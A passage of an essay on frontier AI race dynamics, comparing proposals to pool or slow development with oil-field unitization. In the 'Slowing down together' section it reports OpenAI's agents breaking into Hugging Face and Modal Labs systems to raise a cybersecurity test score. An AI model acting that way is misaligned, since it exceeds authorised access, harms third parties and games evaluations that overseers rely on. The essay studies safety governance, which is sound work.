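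Gan asks how much of the hurry comes from wanting to beat rivals, and how much from each company ignoring the danger it creates for the others. In his main scenario, three developers finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they chose a common pace that suited them all, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 4.1 percent. Removing the prize for winning closes more than 90 percent of that gap in risk if it is removed before the other cause, and 65 percent when averaged over both orders. If the catastrophe risk at full speed is 25 percent, those shares fall to 69 and 44 percent.

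These results depend heavily on Gan's assumption that racing developers put half their computing power into research. He worked out how strong the contest must be to explain that share, but he does not show that companies race this hard.

Another of his results is more useful for comparing this race with the earlier ones. If every developer published its research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the common pace. Sharing findings removes a team's lead because rivals learn how it made its progress, whereas in the Armstrong model they learn only how far it has got, which leaves the lead intact.

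In an experimental game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe step moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5, but each unsafe step raises the chance that the company will lose everything it has earned. The race lasts nine rounds on average. Frontier AI models playing such games tended toward extreme policies, while people's choices varied more.

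In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and they also reacted to their opponent's last move. This fits the Armstrong model, in which a desperate follower forces the leader to take risks, although players in a laboratory risk only their winnings.

### Has competition reduced safety work?

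The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to check new models for dangers, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said automated tests had made the work faster. That may be partly true, and a model that improves only slightly on the last one may need less testing. But automation doesn't explain why outside testers should have so little time.

OpenAI also revised its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, that month. The new version lets the company loosen its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the danger. Even with those conditions, the clause makes OpenAI's precautions depend on the behaviour of its least careful rival, a strategy similar to that of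 the players who matched their opponent's last move.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites several safety researchers who resigned from leading developers in 2024, including members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, and said that release schedules were taking priority over safety. They knew the companies from the inside, but people who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff.

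This evidence shows that competition puts pressure on safety work, but not how much more dangerous the models are as a result. Hill and Stein could use an archive of protein structures to measure the quality of rushed science, but none of the evidence here measures safety itself. Researchers also have no comparison group of similar developers outside the race.

There is also evidence of restraint. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find software vulnerabilities by itself. It gave the model to selected partners, who used it to find and fix bugs before any public release. Epoch AI reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. The same month, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some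 requests to a weaker model.

The delay gave defenders a head start and presumably cost Anthropic some sales. But a developer that holds back a release can still use the unreleased model to build the next one, and its rivals can't copy a model they have no access to. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer delay between building a capability and deploying it makes mutual restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

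### Is it really a race?

Some people doubt that the race has a finish line. Frequent changes of leader support this view, as does the speed with which open-weight models follow. Epoch AI suggests that developers may not all have the same goal. For example, Chinese companies could aim for cheap models that are good enough and leave the most capable ones to others.

The sceptics' argument is a strong one against treating today's market as a contest with one permanent winner, but it is weaker as reassurance about safety. Halibut fishing had no permanent winner either, because another short season came the next year, yet crews still went out in dangerous winds. The sceptics would also have to show that a lead won't start to grow once AI does most of the research, and they can't show that from the record of the past three years.

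Other sceptics think that talk of a race helps to create one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race could encourage people to cut corners on safety. Fudenberg and Koh's model gives the idea some support. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or restraint can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. A firm that keeps hearing that its rivals won't slow down therefore has little reason to slow down itself.

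But changing expectations may not be enough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. With that many projects, the least cautious one may decide the outcome whatever the others believe. However, few of them could have afforded to compete at today's frontier, so far fewer developers need to trust one another.

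*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium, depending on how much better it is to win than to lose. Its model assumes that a country that races keeps a safety level of 85 percent. As a simplified example, suppose two equal rivals have both paused, and racing would raise one country's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent but bring a 15 percent chance of disaster if it wins. That country would gain from racing only if a safe second place were worth less than a tenth as much as winning. If racing raised its chance of winning to 70 percent, it would gain whenever second place was worth less than about half as much as winning.

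By that reasoning, the market alone is a poor reason to take such a risk, since a company can lose the top spot and still take in $10 billion in a quarter. Second place looks nearly worthless only to a developer that believes the leader's advantage will grow, or that power might follow from it.

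## Proposals to pool or slow frontier AI development

Oil firms that wanted to stop racing could keep their own wells and accept quotas, or they could put the whole field under one operator and divide the revenue. People have proposed versions of both for frontier AI. A coordinated slowdown would work much like a quota, and a joint international project would be closer to a single operator.

### OpenAI's promise to stand aside

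In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and to start helping it. AGI here means AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. OpenAI made the promise because it was worried about a race in the last stage of AGI development. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

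Such a promise could make the race safer if rivals believed it, because teams in the Armstrong model take fewer risks when they mind losing less. But OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was safety-minded and how likely it was to succeed, and a company that wanted to keep going could easily find a reason to doubt either.

It is also unclear whether the promise still stands. According to Euronews (2026), OpenAI dropped it from the principles it published in April 2026. Yet the charter was still on OpenAI's website in August, and Not For Private Gain, a campaign over OpenAI's change of structure, lists the promise among the commitments that survived. An agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires OpenAI's for-profit company to publish the charter, though that is a weaker duty than keeping the promise. OpenAI still competes with Anthropic, whose founders say they started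 the company partly to reduce the risks of AI.

### A project modelled on Intelsat

In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggested modeling an international AGI project on the satellite network Intelsat. Other writers had mostly looked to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or to CERN, the European physics laboratory. MacAskill and Hadshar chose Intelsat because they expect AGI to have mainly commercial uses. They consider it proof that several countries can build a commercially and strategically important technology together.

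MacAskill makes a more detailed proposal in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. A small group of democratic countries would found the project and vote in proportion to their shares, with the United States holding 52 percent. They would ban companies from training frontier models outside the project. He thinks most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on AGI and making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. He is not confident in every detail.

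Intelsat's interim agreements let its members postpone their hardest negotiations for five years, and the permanent agreements took another four, as MacAskill notes in *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*. Postponing such negotiations could be riskier for AGI. Oil firms found it hardest to agree on shares after they had drilled, and countries that reopened the terms of an AGI project in its fifth year might likewise find that the country with the data centres and staff no longer needed the others.

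### Slowing down together

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face and Modal Labs, two AI companies, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused model training in response. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

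In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for a slowdown itself.

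In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, and that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on their pace. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

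Endorsing a slower pace is much easier than agreeing on one. At the end of September, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) describes the accord as voluntary. Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

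*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) outlines a law that would include a speed limit. A company that built a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve later models. The company could presumably sell the model in the meantime. By contrast, when Anthropic held back Mythos, most customers had to wait, but the company could still use the model for research.

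Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait by itself. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of fastest progress. These are middle estimates from wide ranges, and those for the longer wait generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

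### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting President Macron hosted. The countries were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though the U.S. Treasury secretary joined the discussions.

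The companies promised outside testing and ways to shut their models down. But the signatories set no common limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French safety group, said the declaration was weak. The declaration also doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

The most useful part of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) may be technical. Its signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared standards and tools. On the Prentice oil field, firms' differing estimates of porosity helped delay a unit for years. AI developers could have similar trouble with any limit that depends on how dangerous a model is, if each company measures danger in its own way.

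### The conditions that helped oil firms agree

The table compares the four proposals on the conditions that mattered most in the oil fields.

| | OpenAI's promise | Intelsat-style project | Company slowdown | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the parties unsure who will lead? | More so in 2018 than now | Less so, since the U.S. is ahead | Yes, among the top few | Matters less, as it divides nothing |
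| Is there a simple formula for shares? | No | Yes, but countries must negotiate the shares | Not needed for a waiting period | Not needed |
| Can others see compliance? | Hardly | Inside the project | Partly, with evaluators | Depends on future tests |
| Can a majority bind holdouts? | No | Only in member countries | Not without a law | No |
| Does anyone gain from the whole? | No | Yes, the members | No | No |

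Oil firms agreed to pool most easily before they drilled, when nobody knew whose lease was rich. The leading AI companies should also be unsure who will win, since the best model has changed about every seven weeks. But each company knows what its own unreleased models can do and can only guess about its rivals' models, much like a firm that has drilled on its own lease. The uncertainty could also disappear if the leader's advantage starts to grow once AI does most of the research.

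Computing power is AI's closest equivalent to acreage. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than rely on rules that require judging each model's safety. Suppose three companies use 60, 30 and 10 units of computing power for research and agree to cut the total from 100 to 50. If each halves its use, the smallest company may complain that it can never catch up. If each is instead limited to 20 units, the largest loses two-thirds of its research computing and the smallest loses nothing. Caps based on past use would also reward companies for buying more chips before the agreement, just as scallop fishers built up a catch record to qualify for quotas.

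A waiting period avoids this argument because every company waits equally long. If one company finishes a model a month before another and both wait 60 days, the first keeps its one-month lead. The companies would still have to agree on which models are capable enough to require the wait.

Cheating on a waiting period would be harder to see than cheating on an oil quota. Regulators could measure the oil leaving a field, yet large amounts of "hot oil", produced above the quota, still left East Texas. A company that used a new model for its own research would not have to release anything. Evaluators inside the company might notice. Anthropic has begun working with some, but this reassures its rivals only about Anthropic. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that restraint lasts best when every firm can see what the others are doing.

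Holdouts are an even bigger obstacle. In Oklahoma, the owners of 63 percent of the acreage could force the rest into a unit. The AI developers that endorsed a slower pace can't force others to join them. Amodei's proposed law would apply to every frontier company in the United States and would let the government block releases and internal training that posed an unacceptable risk. Other companies may suspect that the law suits Anthropic, which already does some of what it would require, just as small oil firms distrusted the bills that large ones supported. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making its accord binding, but the accord doesn't limit the speed of development.

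The federal government had reason to favour units on its own land because it collected royalties on the whole oil field's output. Nobody owns the AI frontier in that way. The U.S. government would gain from safer AI, but it also wants American companies to beat Chinese ones, so it cares about the American share of the benefits as well as the total. An Intelsat-style project comes closest to having an owner, because its members would hold shares in the whole project.

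### Antitrust law

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, under what is called the rule of reason. But they automatically condemn certain kinds of agreement, including some between competitors to limit output. Lawfare warns that a pause in AI development could fall into this group. A pause needs clear rules about what starts it, what ends it and who decides in order to work, but those rules make it look more like an agreement about when to sell.

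Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies didn't have to wait for one. On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of all paying subscribers. They argue that an agreed slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

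Much of the evidence in Huamani's account consists of public statements, so the subscribers may struggle to prove that the companies made a definite agreement. The subscribers also accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. A slowdown required by law would therefore still be possible even if the subscribers won.

An antitrust exemption looks unlikely for now. Trump has rejected calls for regulation, and Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude. His concern is reasonable, since quotas that conserved oil also supported a cartel.

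Regulators could also make safety cooperation easier without a new law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, looks for ways to allow such cooperation without abandoning the core principles of competition law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could, as Lawfare describes, issue guidance saying that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

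Antitrust guidance would probably be enough for joint testing or for sharing news of a dangerous incident. It would help less with an agreed limit on the pace of development, which restricts output much more directly, and it wouldn't stop customers from suing. An antitrust exemption might not achieve much by itself either. When Texas removed its antitrust barrier to oil units, the change made little difference at first.

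### Would pooling concentrate power?

Courts and regulators had authority over an oil unit's operator, but a single project that built AGI might soon be stronger than any institution meant to control it. MacAskill's design depends on a monopoly, even though he warns that AGI tends to concentrate power, because human labour would lose its value and the army and the economy could in principle obey one person.

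He answers that partner countries would have votes, and that the rules would lapse unless members renewed them. This would be safer than letting one country or company win the race alone. But if several developers would otherwise stay close together, as they are now, the project would create the monopoly that makes those safeguards necessary. With 52 percent of the votes, the United States could win any decision that needed only a simple majority, so the other members' protection would depend on which decisions needed a larger majority.

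Sharing the project among countries also risks spreading the technology. A reader commenting on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought this would be hard, perhaps impossible, to prevent, and that this difficulty alone could make the project undesirable. MacAskill's design includes strict information security, but each new member would add people who might leak something.

A slowdown avoids most of these problems because the companies stay separate. It could still protect today's leaders from newcomers, especially if the caps were based on past computing power.

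### Is delay worth it?

Operating oil fields as single units increased the amount of oil that firms eventually recovered, whereas an AI slowdown would mainly make people wait longer for the technology. Amodei accepts that this delay would do harm, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

The usual reply is that a delay can raise the chance of getting the benefits at all. Suppose people value benefits 5 percent less for each year they wait, and there is a 10 percent chance that AI will cause a disaster that destroys all the benefits. A one-year delay is then worthwhile if it lowers that risk below about 5.3 percent. A two-month delay, Lifland's estimate of how much the longer waiting period would delay the automation of AI research, only has to lower it below about 9.2 percent.

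Whether a delay reduces risk depends on how people use the time. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful AI might go wrong. He expects an extra year or two to be much more useful now, because current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

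AI also differs from oil in who gains from cooperation. The firms in an oil unit shared the extra oil, so each had a financial reason to join. Most of the benefit of avoiding an AI disaster would go to people who own no part of the AI companies, while the companies would bear much of the cost of waiting. The companies would therefore tend to choose a shorter delay than the public would want.

### Countries outside the agreement

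American law cannot make Chinese developers wait, and their models have been about seven months behind American ones on average. Lifland estimates that the longer waiting period would delay the automation of white-collar work by at least half of that time. The gap has sometimes been only four months, and a five-month delay would then be enough to lose the lead.

If the United States slowed its AI development, it might lose less ground to China than expected, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and would probably slow down too. Amodei also wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China. These restrictions resemble the boundary wells on the Slaughter oil field, on which operators spent heavily and which would not have been needed if the field had been run as a single unit.

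Lifland thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without falling behind.

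Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because he doesn't want authoritarian countries to build powerful AI first. But he too wants talks with China, and he welcomed the White House's steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would give each government some practice in judging whether the other's reports are honest, though it wouldn't limit how fast either country develops AI.
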